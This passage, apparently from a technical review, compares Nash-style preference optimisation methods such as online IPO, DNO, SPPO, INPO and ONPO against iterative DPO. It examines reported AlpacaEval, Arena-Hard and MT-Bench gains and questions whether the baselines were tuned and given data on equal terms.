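where C is at least 1 and β increases as τ(t + 2)/2 in round t. The experiments keep β fixed at 3τ, which is close to what this schedule prescribes for the first few rounds. The number of rounds is the bigger problem. With τ = 0.00167 and three rounds, the bound is at least 2.9 million, and it would take more than 11 million rounds to bring it below 1. The theorem shows that the algorithm heads for the right place in the long run, but it gives no useful information about a policy after three rounds.

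A result about single rounds is more relevant to such short runs. The exact multiplicative-weights update maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − β KL(π‖π_t), and an unchanged policy scores ½ on this objective. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the new policy must have a win rate of at least ½ + β KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) against the old one. For A and B, the guaranteed win rate is 56% and the actual rate is 69%. The guarantee applies to a trained policy only if training comes close to the exact update, and it holds only when the oracle judges the comparisons. It also covers only comparisons with the previous policy. When preferences are cyclic, each new policy can beat the one before it and training can still return to the policy it started from.

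## What advantage did the original papers report, and under what conditions?

Four papers from 2024 gave the first evidence that Nash-style methods score higher than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the reported leads range from 3 to 14 points of length-controlled win rate, and on a summarisation task online IPO won about 61% of its direct comparisons with online DPO. These results are now dated because the policies had at most eight billion parameters and the judges were PaLM 2 and versions of GPT-4. The baselines also differ widely. The DNO experiments included DPO only in its offline form, and the iterative DPO baseline in the SPPO experiments scored below a publicly available iterative DPO model.

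### Online IPO and IPO-MD on summarisation

Calandriello and colleagues took a 770-million-parameter policy that already had supervised fine-tuning for summarisation and trained it further, using news articles from the XSum dataset as prompts. The oracle was a three-billion-parameter preference model trained on about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used PaLM 2 to judge the results.

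Every method got fresh data at every training step. The policy wrote two new summaries of an article, and the oracle estimated the probability that one was better than the other. Online DPO and online IPO both used this probability as a soft label, so they had the same information. The initial policy remained the reference for all 30,000 steps.

The tuning was unusually fair. For each of five values of the regularisation strength, Calandriello and colleagues saved the policy every 2,000 steps and tested it against a fixed policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL). This gave online DPO and online IPO 75 candidates each. IPO-MD and Nash-MD had 150 each because they were also tested with two different blends. After picking the best settings, they trained each method again with three random seeds. For each pair of methods, they compared every run of one with every run of the other,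 using 2,000 articles per comparison.

| Method | Win rate against online DPO (standard deviation) | Win rate against RL |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% (3.8) | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% (2.8) | 77.8% |
| Nash-MD | 48.0% (4.1) | 72.9% |
| Online DPO | – | 72.7% |

With 2,000 articles, the choice of articles alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Most of the 3.8 points must therefore come from differences between training runs with identical settings. Online IPO's lead is much larger than this variation, but a gap of three or four points between two single runs would fall within it.

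Nash-MD's derivation follows the game most directly, but it had no lead over online DPO, so aiming at a Nash equilibrium was not enough to beat that baseline. It also lost 61% of its comparisons with IPO-MD. Different regularisation may have contributed, because the two methods share an end point only when their settings match, and the tuned τ was 1 for IPO-MD and 0.008 for Nash-MD. Nash-MD also updates only one of the two responses in each comparison, which can make its gradient noisier.

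The settings that Calandriello and colleagues used cast doubt on their conclusion that online IPO and IPO-MD came closer to the Nash policy than the other methods did. The regularised equilibrium multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor proportional to exp(w(y)/τ), where w(y) is the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at τ = 1, the best value for online IPO, one response's probability can rise relative to another's by at most a factor of about 2.7. Even if the oracle ranked all responses without noise, this equilibrium would win only about 58% of comparisons against the initial policy. Yet online IPO won 79% against an RL policy that started from the same model and that the team had selected for its results against that model. The online IPO policy had probably moved far past the equilibrium, unless the code scaled log-probabilities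 differently from the formula. The win rates are good evidence that online IPO produced better summaries in the judge's view, but weak evidence that it found the Nash policy.

### DNO against offline DPO

Direct Nash Optimization started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It took its prompts from UltraFeedback, which contains about 60,000 prompts with rated responses from several models, and split them into three parts, using one per round. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the pairs, wrote the gold responses and judged the finished policy on AlpacaEval 2.0.

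| Policy | LC win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, one epoch | 10.8 | 7.0 | 6.88 |
| Offline DPO, four epochs | 19.5 | 18.2 | 7.38 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 16.2 | 16.1 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive, three rounds | 21.6 | 19.2 | 7.46 |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.6 | 25.0 | 7.48 |

DNO leads offline DPO by 6.8 points in raw win rate but only 3.1 points in length-controlled win rate. Neither figure measures an advantage over iterative DPO. The table reports DNO-Prct, so the experiment compares one form of DPO with another. The offline baseline trained for four epochs on existing responses to all the prompts. DNO trained on new responses from the policy as well as the gold responses, using a different third of the prompts in each round.

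A further experiment suggests that the order of training accounts for much of the difference. The team shuffled all the pairs from DNO's three rounds and trained the initial model on them in a single pass, so most of the pairs no longer came from the policy being trained. The LC win rate was 18.6%, 4.0 points below DNO and slightly below offline DPO. But this variant had the highest MT-Bench score of all, 7.70, so training in rounds helped on LC win rate but not on MT-Bench.

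The choice of training pairs also affected the results. SPIN, an earlier self-play method, always treats the gold response as the winner and the policy's own response as the loser. DNO-Restrictive uses GPT-4-Turbo as a judge but keeps only the pairs that the gold response wins. Full DNO also trains on pairs in which the policy beats GPT-4-Turbo, which made up 64% of the new pairs by the third round. Its raw win rate was 5.8 points higher than DNO-Restrictive's, but its LC win rate was only 1.0 point higher. In a one-epoch test of offline DPO, dropping the pairs with a narrow margin, a third of the data, raised the raw win rate from 9.6% to 11.6%.

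DNO's best-known score, an LC win rate of 33%, comes from a larger run that used about ten times as many prompts and lasted six rounds. No DPO baseline was trained on that data. The starting model, Orca-2.5, also had a low score, since two more epochs of supervised fine-tuning alone would have raised it from 10.8% to 15.9%. Between the second and sixth rounds of the larger run, the LC win rate more than doubled while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 6.97.

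The DNO paper also compares DNO with the self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues, which was trained with a form of iterative DPO. DNO's raw win rate was 25.0%, against 20.4% for a self-rewarding model with ten times as many parameters. But GPT-4-Turbo labelled DNO's training pairs, while the self-rewarding model labelled its own, and the paper attributes DNO's lead at least partly to better labels.

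### SPPO against iterative DPO and iterative IPO

The SPPO experiments come closer to a controlled test. The SPPO team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds, each with about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts and five responses per prompt. The oracle was PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. The team also ran iterative DPO and iterative IPO with the same prompts and oracle, and tuned each method to maximise its PairRM win rate. The initial model had an LC win rate of 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the benchmark's usual judge. Each cell below gives the LC win rate, then the raw win rate.

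| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8 / 20.4 | 24.2 / 24.5 | 22.3 / 23.4 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8 / 20.8 | 21.1 / 23.4 | 20.1 / 22.5 |
| SPPO | 24.8 / 23.5 | 26.9 / 27.6 | 28.5 / 31.0 |

After one round, SPPO leads iterative DPO by only 1.0 point of LC win rate. After three rounds the lead is 6.2 points, partly because SPPO kept improving and partly because iterative DPO got worse. A developer who kept the best policy from each method would see a lead of 4.3 points. (The paper's text mentions an LC win rate of 25.45% for IPO, but no IPO policy in its own table reaches that figure.)

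The pattern could arise because the three losses share the same first-step direction and their differences have more time to accumulate over later rounds. The baseline's settings may also have suited the first round better than the third. The table is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because each method has only one training run.

The SPPO team also tested a second iterative DPO model, from the company Snorkel, which started from the same Mistral model and also trained for three rounds. It reached an LC win rate of 26.4% and a raw win rate of 30.2%, which are 2.1 and 0.8 points below SPPO's. Its LC win rate was 4.1 points above that of the team's own iterative DPO model in the third round, a gap about two thirds the size of SPPO's lead over that baseline. The two iterative DPO models therefore differed more in LC win rate than SPPO and Snorkel's model did.

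SPPO also scored highest on the other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, it scored 7.59, compared with 7.58 for Snorkel's model and 7.09 for the team's own iterative DPO. The Mistral model scored 7.51 before this training, so the team's iterative DPO training evidently hurt performance on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 23.3 and Snorkel's model 20.7. The team reported no Arena-Hard score for its own iterative DPO.

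SPPO's theory relies on each response's win rate against the whole policy, but a better estimate of that win rate barely helped. The main experiment compared each response with all five samples and reached an LC win rate of 28.5% after three rounds. A version that used only the winner and the loser of the training pair reached 28.3%. This version trains on the same two responses per prompt as DPO, and its only extra information is PairRM's probability, which DPO reduces to a label. Most of SPPO's lead must therefore come from the form of the loss or from the settings.

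SPPO's highest score came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose LC win rate rose from 22.9% to 38.8% in three rounds. The team did not run iterative DPO from that model, so it is unknown how much of the 15.9-point gain iterative DPO would have matched.

### INPO with a pairwise preference model

INPO has the largest reported lead. Zhang and colleagues followed the open recipe of *RLHF Workflow*, with three rounds and a new set of prompts in each. They started from that project's supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of Llama-3-8B and used its 8B pairwise preference model as the oracle. They ran the baselines, iterative DPO and SPPO, themselves from public code. They then repeated the comparison from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. They used the standard judge for each of the three benchmarks.

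| Initial model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| SFT | Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SFT | SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| SFT | INPO without KL | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| SFT | INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |
| Instruct | none | 24.8 | 21.2 | 7.97 |
| Instruct | Iterative DPO | 35.4 | 37.1 | 8.35 |
| Instruct | SPPO | 39.2 | 37.9 | 8.42 |
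| Instruct | INPO | 41.8 | 42.5 | 8.43 |

Starting from the SFT model, INPO beats iterative DPO by 14.1 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 8.2 on Arena-Hard. Starting from the Instruct model, the leads are 6.4 and 5.4 points. All four gaps are larger than the sampling error expected from the benchmarks' prompts. The MT-Bench gaps of 0.14 and 0.08 are too small to mean much.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Instruct model had less room to improve because it had already gone through preference training. This could explain why INPO reached about the same AlpacaEval score from both starting points. The explanation fits Arena-Hard less well, since INPO scored 4.7 points higher there when it started from the Instruct model. INPO's lead shrank on both benchmarks mainly because iterative DPO also did better from the Instruct model, by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Part of the 14.1-point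 gap may therefore reflect how poorly the DPO recipe worked from the SFT model.

In the same table, SPPO leads iterative DPO on AlpacaEval by 4.3 points when training starts from the SFT model and by 3.8 when it starts from the Instruct model. These leads are close to the 4.3-point gap between the two methods' best policies in the SPPO paper's own experiment. On Arena-Hard, SPPO is 0.4 points behind iterative DPO from one starting model and 0.8 ahead from the other. Because the AlpacaEval lead doesn't carry over to Arena-Hard, it is hard to attribute to a generally better policy.

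Without the KL term, INPO becomes repeated IPO, but it still leads iterative DPO by 13.1 points on AlpacaEval and 6.9 on Arena-Hard. The KL term, which anchors the model to the initial policy, adds only 1.0 and 1.3 points, and a single lucky or unlucky training run could produce differences this small.

The result also conflicts with the SPPO experiments, where iterative IPO finished 2.2 points below iterative DPO. Here, a closely related method finished 13.1 points above iterative DPO. Both teams trained on the best and worst of several responses for three rounds. The squared loss alone cannot explain both outcomes, so the base model, the oracle, the prompts or the settings must have a large effect. SPPO's oracle, PairRM, has a twentieth as many parameters as INPO's. The settings may also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO but describe no search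 for iterative DPO.

The preference model cannot fully explain INPO's lead over iterative DPO. INPO also led when both methods used a Bradley–Terry reward model as the oracle, and switching iterative DPO from that reward model to the preference model raised its AlpacaEval score by only 0.2 points.

Comparisons across papers need more caution than comparisons within one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an LC win rate of 22.9% in the SPPO paper and 24.8% in the INPO paper, before either team trained it. That 1.9-point difference is about as large as SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model.

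### ONPO

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), a successor to INPO from many of the same researchers. ONPO drops the KL terms from the game and updates the policy twice per round. It is "optimistic" because it assumes that each response's win rate will change little between rounds, so the latest win rates predict the next ones well.

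ONPO keeps two policies, an auxiliary one and the one that writes the responses. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses and the oracle labels them. Developers first update the auxiliary policy on these pairs with a squared loss like INPO's. They then start from the new auxiliary policy and apply the same update again, on the same pairs, to get the policy for the next round. The next round begins from the auxiliary policy, so the second update does not carry over. If every update is exact, the policy after three rounds satisfies, up to a constant,

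$$\log\frac{\pi_4(y)}{\pi_1(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(w_1(y) + w_2(y) + 2w_3(y)\big)$$

ONPO counts the latest win rates twice. After one round, this is the same as the ordinary update with twice the step size. The two methods differ by more than step size only in later rounds, when ONPO gives its newest data extra weight. Comparing them at equal β would therefore mix the benefit of optimism with the effect of a larger step, so a fair test would tune β separately for each method.

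In theory, ONPO's advantage is a bound that shrinks faster as rounds are added. Let D be the largest KL divergence between any policy and the initial one. After T rounds, the duality gap of the average policy is at most 4√D/T with ONPO, compared with 4√D/√T for the ordinary update. The KL divergence is 300 for a policy that puts all its probability on one 300-token response whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1 under the initial policy. With D = 300, the ONPO bound falls below 1 after 70 rounds, and the ordinary update's bound only after 4,800. Since the duality gap can never exceed 1, neither bound limits it after three rounds. The guarantee also applies to the average policy, while Zhang and colleagues use the last one.

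On AlpacaEval 2.0, the ONPO paper reports relative gains of 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B over the strongest baseline. INPO's LC win rate when trained from the SFT model was 42.6%. If that was the strongest baseline, a 9.9% relative gain would be 4.2 points. INPO's headline improvement of "at least 27.7%" is also relative, and corresponds to its 8.2-point lead over iterative DPO on Arena-Hard.

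Zhang and colleagues compare ONPO mainly with other methods for general preferences, so its gains over the strongest baseline do not measure the difference between ONPO and iterative DPO. Across all the base models and benchmarks, they describe ONPO as better than or comparable to the baselines, a weaker claim than the two AlpacaEval figures alone suggest.

### How equal were the conditions?

The 2024 experiments control for different things. Calandriello and colleagues matched the data and repeated the runs, but only on a single task with a small policy. The SPPO team matched the data and the selection method but did not repeat the runs. INPO's largest lead comes from an experiment with one run per method, and a hyperparameter search is documented only for INPO. The DNO comparison changes both the data and the training schedule.

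| Comparison | Same prompts | Same samples per prompt | Same oracle | Equal tuning | Response lengths given | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO and IPO-MD against online DPO | yes | yes, two | yes | yes for IPO; IPO-MD had twice as many candidates | no | 3 |
| DNO against offline DPO | same collection, different schedule | no; five new responses and a gold response against existing responses | GPT-4-Turbo for both, with different rating scales | brief searches, no count given | yes | 1 |
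| SPPO against the team's iterative DPO and IPO | yes | yes, five | yes, PairRM | same selection rule | yes | 1 |
| INPO against iterative DPO | yes, from the same recipe | eight in the shared recipe | yes | five step sizes for INPO; no search described for DPO | no | 1 |

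## Was iterative DPO given the same data and the same tuning?

DNO's baseline was not trained on fresh responses, and the INPO paper reports a search over settings only for INPO. Other experiments show that either of these differences can change a score by more points than some of the disputed leads.

### What fresh data is worth

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured the value of fresh data by running the same IPO loss online and offline. They trained 770-million-parameter policies on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, which stood in for human judgment, relabelled every pair of responses. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. The online policy wrote new pairs at every step, and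 a smaller preference model, trained on the same relabelled pairs, picked the winners. Both policies therefore relied on the same preference data, but only the online policy had fresh responses.

Tang and colleagues tuned the offline methods more than the online ones. They used a single configuration online, but tried different learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths offline. They then compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so neither side could win just by moving further from it. At equal divergence, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and they reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Their lead was clearest on summarisation and helpfulness.

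Tang and colleagues also saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on the result. The responses and labels were the same as in the online run, but most pairs no longer came from the policy being trained. The new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. The shuffling experiment in the DNO paper, which lowered LC win rate by 4.0 points, is consistent with this result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the latest version of the policy.

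Under the proof by Calandriello and colleagues, the online policy in this experiment was trained with a Nash-style method and the offline one was not. A comparison based only on those labels could attribute the whole gap to the game, even though both policies were trained with the same loss. On two of three tasks, the gap also appeared with a simpler loss that imitates the better of two responses. When both responses are freshly sampled from the current policy, the average of ∇log π(y_w) is 2g, where g is again the gradient of the win rate against that policy. Fresh sampling therefore makes even this loss, which has no connection to game theory, follow the game's gradient direction on average.

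Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the effect on AlpacaEval 2.0. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, using the open reward model Athene-RM-8B as the oracle. They varied how often the model generating the responses was updated to the latest weights, and kept the learning rate, β and the fixed reference policy the same across runs.

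| Update of the response-writing model | LC win rate (standard error) |
|---|---|
| No training | 27.3 (1.3) |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2 (1.5) |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 (1.0) |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 (1.2) |
| Every step (online DPO) | 83.1 (1.0) |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 29.9 points, about twice INPO's largest lead over iterative DPO. Updating every ten steps achieved nearly all of this gain. Even the offline run trained on responses from the initial policy, so its data became outdated only as the policy changed.

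The gap between offline and iterative DPO was smaller in *RLHF Workflow*, at 8.8 points (22.5% versus 31.3%), but still well above DNO's 3.1-point lead over offline DPO. DNO's lead is therefore not evidence that the game-theoretic objective helps, because iteration alone could account for it.

### Reference policies, old pairs and pair selection

Two methods that both sample fresh responses can still differ in other ways, such as whether the reference policy stays fixed. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained online DPO on mathematics problems without updating the reference, the responses collapsed to very short ones and the validation reward fell. Updating the reference along with the response-writing model prevented this. In their instruction-following runs, however, the LC win rate reached 83.1% with a fixed reference. The better choice evidently depends on the task, so a careful evaluator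 would try the baseline both ways.

The handling of old pairs can't explain much of INPO's lead, because INPO and the iterative DPO runs in *RLHF Workflow* both continued from the latest policy each round and trained only on new pairs. The algorithm described in *RLHF Workflow* instead restarts from the initial policy each round and trains on all pairs collected so far. Over three rounds, the team's change meant processing three batches of pairs rather than 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which matches their remark that it saved half the training time. They saw no loss of performance.

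Pair selection is also similar in the INPO comparison, because Zhang and colleagues reused the rule of pairing the best of eight responses with the worst. It is unclear how much pair selection matters in general. In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, training on every combination of a correct and an incorrect response did about as well as training on one random combination. Tang and colleagues found that widening the quality difference within each pair did not by itself improve offline training. Taking at least one of the two responses from the starting policy helped more. Pairs with both responses from a much stronger policy improved the offline policy only slightly.

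A label such as "iterative" is not enough to establish any of this. For example, *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant of DPO called SamPO. "Iterative SamPO" is called iterative because it repeatedly updates the reference model, and its training pairs come from existing datasets such as UltraFeedback. Iterative DPO, as defined here, also requires new responses in every round.

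### INPO's baseline

INPO's lead over iterative DPO is the largest of the original claims, at 14.1 points of LC win rate when training starts from the SFT model. Zhang and colleagues implemented the baseline from *RLHF Workflow* and its public code. They used the same learning rate and batch size for INPO, but the remaining settings differ.

| Setting | Iterative DPO recipe | INPO |
|---|---|---|
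| Loss | logistic | squared |
| Reference | initial policy, fixed | one third initial policy, two thirds latest policy |
| β | 0.1 | 0.005, chosen from 0.1, 0.01, 0.0075, 0.005 and 0.002 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Training pairs | best and worst of eight | best and worst of eight |

Choosing the luckiest of five runs could not produce a 14-point lead. If five equally good policies had scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would score about 1.7 points above the average. The more serious problem is the baseline's β, which was apparently copied unchanged from the recipe.

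The two β values do not mean the same thing, but one can compare how quickly each loss stops pushing on a pair. Let the gap be the amount by which training has raised the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, measured from the initial policy. A gap of 30 is modest, at 0.05 per token for two responses of 300 tokens each. DPO weights the pair by σ(−β × gap), and INPO by the distance from its target of 100. At a gap of 30, the weights have fallen to these shares of their starting values:

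| | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | INPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first round | 9% | 85% | 70% |
| At the start of the second round | 9% | 85% | 90% |

INPO's share rises in the second round because two thirds of its reference moves to the new policy, so only a third of the old gap still counts. DPO's share stays at 9% because its reference does not move. DPO therefore does little to widen the gap further on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, while INPO keeps widening it. DPO's behavior may be desirable caution or premature stopping, but it results from β and the reference, and a developer can change both while still using DPO. With β = 0.01, the value that Lanchantin and colleagues used for instruction following, most of the difference disappears.

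The reproduced baseline also scored lower than the original. Using the same kind of Bradley–Terry reward model as oracle, Zhang and colleagues measured an LC win rate of 28.3% and an Arena-Hard score of 24.2 for iterative DPO, compared with 31.3% and 29.1 in *RLHF Workflow*. The SFT model, however, had a higher LC win rate in the reproduction (16.0% against 10.2%), so the checkpoints or the evaluations must have differed. Iterative DPO therefore gained 12.3 points over the SFT model in the reproduction and 21.1 in the original. Simply substituting the published LC win rate for iterative DPO reduces INPO's lead with the reward model from 9.3 to 6.3 points.

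With more aggressive settings, the *RLHF Workflow* team's iterative DPO reached an LC win rate of 44.84%, above INPO's 42.6%, and an Arena-Hard score of 35.7. The team did not release that policy as their main result because its scores on academic benchmarks fell sharply and they suspected overfitting to the chat benchmarks. They chose the policy with a 31.3% LC win rate after people had checked its answers to random prompts.

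Across six academic benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report averages of 55.5 for the SFT model, 58.8 for iterative DPO and 60.0 for INPO. INPO therefore raised its AlpacaEval score without a general loss of ability, whereas the aggressive version of iterative DPO apparently did lose ability. INPO's 1.2-point advantage over iterative DPO comes almost entirely from two tests, one of following explicit instructions and one of avoiding common falsehoods. On grade-school mathematics, iterative DPO was slightly ahead, with 81.3 against 80.8. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the averages were 57.8 before training, 57.2 after iterative DPO and 57.9 after INPO.

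In the INPO experiments, one well-chosen configuration of INPO beat one standard configuration of iterative DPO. The two configurations differed in loss, effective strength of regularisation and reference policy. Attributing the improvement to the squared loss or the game formulation would also require DPO runs with several smaller values of β and with a moving reference policy.

### How far iterative DPO moves without the game

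Published scores for iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 range from about 20% to more than 80%. All the policies in this table have seven or eight billion parameters.

| Source of the run | Initial model | Oracle | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLHF Workflow* | Llama-3-8B, SFT | UltraRM-13B | 20.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, best round | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 24.2 |
| Snorkel | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 26.4 |
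| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, SFT | 8B preference model | 28.5 |
| *RLHF Workflow* | Llama-3-8B, SFT | the team's own reward model | 31.3 |
| *RLHF Workflow*, with length penalty | Llama-3-8B, SFT | the team's own reward model | 38.1 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, updates every 10 steps | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Athene-RM-8B | 81.6 |

The three runs from *RLHF Workflow* are the most informative because they share an initial model and a training recipe. Replacing UltraRM-13B with the team's own reward model raised the LC win rate by 10.6 points. Adding a length penalty to the reward raised it by another 6.8 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 29.1 to 22.1. Together, the two changes raised the LC win rate by 17.4 points, more than INPO's largest lead, with no change to the DPO loss.

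The rest of the table can't be used to rank the recipes, since the runs differ in initial model, oracle, prompts and update frequency. Even the offline DPO policy of Lanchantin and colleagues, the weakest they trained, scores 53.2%, more than ten points above INPO. This is weak evidence that offline DPO is the better method, because Meta had already trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extensively, and Athene-RM-8B may reward qualities that the AlpacaEval judge also prefers.

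High scores are also a poor guide to other abilities. After online DPO on the chat prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues' policy solved 35.0% of the problems in the Math500 mathematics test, down from 47.4% before training.

*RLHF Workflow* reports that its main policy scored 31.3% with the usual AlpacaEval configuration and 37.2% with another configuration of the GPT-4 Turbo judge. This 5.9-point difference is almost as large as INPO's 6.4-point lead over iterative DPO when training starts from the Instruct model. A comparison of training methods therefore needs the same initial model, oracle and evaluation for both methods, and preferably the same team running both.

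### What happens when researchers tune every loss alike

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave eight losses the same hyperparameter search in offline training. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. They trained 3B and 8B Llama models and a 7B Mistral model. They conclude that the reported advantages over DPO often vanish and that the alternatives perform about as well as DPO or worse. This is the overall pattern, but IPO had the highest AlpacaEval LC win rate for Mistral, and other losses came first elsewhere.

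On summarisation, DPO won 91.2% of 500 comparisons with reference summaries and IPO won 91.4%, a difference of one summary. The experiments also show how much an untuned β can distort a comparison. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added and tuned a β parameter in two losses that originally had none, AlpacaEval LC win rate on the 8B model rose by 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 points for ORPO.

The losses did separate into two groups for the 8B Llama and the Mistral model, with all four pairwise losses beating all four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Pairwise losses, such as DPO and IPO, depend only on the gap between winner and loser. Pointwise losses push the winner up and the loser down separately. Eight methods can be divided into a top four and a bottom four in 70 ways, so this separation would arise by chance with probability 1/70, or 0.014.

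SPPO is a pointwise method. With hard labels, its loss equals the squared part of the Cal-DPO loss, up to a constant factor. Cal-DPO, one of the four pointwise losses in the study, also includes a DPO term. If the offline results carried over, SPPO should do worse than iterative DPO, but in the original experiments it did better on AlpacaEval.

Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their conclusions do not automatically apply to online or iterative training. Offline, every loss is applied to the same pairs throughout training, whereas online the differences between losses can grow from round to round. In the tuned online experiment of Calandriello and colleagues, IPO won about 61% of its comparisons with DPO, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. That result may also be compatible with the offline one, since two policies can each beat a weak reference 91% of the time and still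 differ clearly when a judge compares them directly. The offline study cannot rule out an online advantage for Nash-style losses, but it does show that a comparison at default settings is weak evidence for one.

### SPPO's lead after equal tuning

Poor tuning of the baseline is a weaker explanation for SPPO's results. Wu and colleagues selected every method's settings by PairRM win rate, and SPPO's best policy still led iterative DPO by 4.3 points. Zhang and colleagues found leads of about the same size in experiments where SPPO was itself a baseline, so they had no reason to favour it.

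Using the same selection criterion for each method does not guarantee that each reaches its best benchmark score. PairRM is the training oracle, so selecting by PairRM score favors settings that fit its preferences, including any bias it has. The AlpacaEval judge may rank answers differently, particularly after length control, and iterative DPO had produced longer answers than SPPO. A method that optimizes for the oracle more aggressively could therefore score higher during selection but lower on the benchmark. If this happened to iterative DPO, SPPO would still have a practical advantage, but it would reflect robustness to a flawed oracle rather than progress towards a Nash equilibrium.

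Snorkel's iterative DPO policy finished only 2.1 points behind SPPO's. Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to choose among several answers from each finished policy, which improved Snorkel's policy by 3.57% and SPPO's by 3.6%. By this measure, both policies gained about equally from PairRM, so there is little sign that SPPO had made better use of PairRM during training.

SPPO's lead in LC win rate is therefore between about two and four points, depending on which iterative DPO policy is the baseline. If each score has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.4 to 2.1 points. The lead over Snorkel's policy could then be noise, while the lead over Wu and colleagues' baseline is two to three standard errors. These standard errors don't include variation between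 training runs.

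## What have later re-runs and repeated trials found?

Researchers returned to all three methods in 2026. In the closest new test, the Nash-style method INPO beat an exploratory variant of online DPO by about five points of LC win rate, averaged over three training runs each. Such a result can be fragile, since in the same experiment INPO scored below the model it started from when the step size was larger. An apparent re-run of SPPO's baselines repeats the 2024 figures, and a re-implementation of DNO-Prct mainly provides evidence about gold responses.

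### INPO against an exploratory form of DPO

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO and with XPO, Xie and colleagues' variant of online DPO. Both methods used a reward model as the oracle and ran for three rounds, with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round. Nan and colleagues trained every setting three times, whereas the DNO, SPPO and INPO papers relied on single runs.

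XPO targets a weakness of on-policy sampling, which is that a policy cannot learn from a good response it almost never writes. It keeps the DPO loss, using the initial policy as a fixed reference, and adds a term that lowers the probability of the initial policy's responses. This shifts probability towards responses the initial policy rarely wrote. XPO also samples partly from the initial policy. In this experiment, it drew eight responses per prompt from the current policy and eight from the initial one, while INPO drew only eight, all from the current policy.

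INPO has the same weakness in theory. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO very probably stays far from the equilibrium until the number of samples is comparable to e^(1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.0025, the value in their default INPO runs, that number is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. They designed this game to be hard, and real preferences may be much easier.

The table gives means and standard deviations over the three runs. A smaller β means a larger step. DENPO is Nan and colleagues' own method.

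| Method | β | LC, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | LC, GPT-4o mini as judge | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.6 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 6.64 |
| XPO | – | 40.8 ± 0.6 | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 45.3 ± 2.6 | 6.91 |
| INPO | 0.0075 (default) | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 6.99 |
| INPO | 0.00375 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 52.1 ± 2.6 | 48.6 ± 2.0 | 6.92 |
| INPO | 0.00188 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 46.3 ± 2.9 | 38.7 ± 2.4 | 6.47 |
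| INPO | 0.00094 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 17.7 ± 5.4 | 5.38 |
| DENPO | 0.0075 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 50.7 ± 2.1 | 6.93 |
| DENPO | 0.00094 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 55.1 ± 2.2 | 7.04 |

GPT-4o mini also judged Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, so those two columns are not comparable with scores from the original papers.

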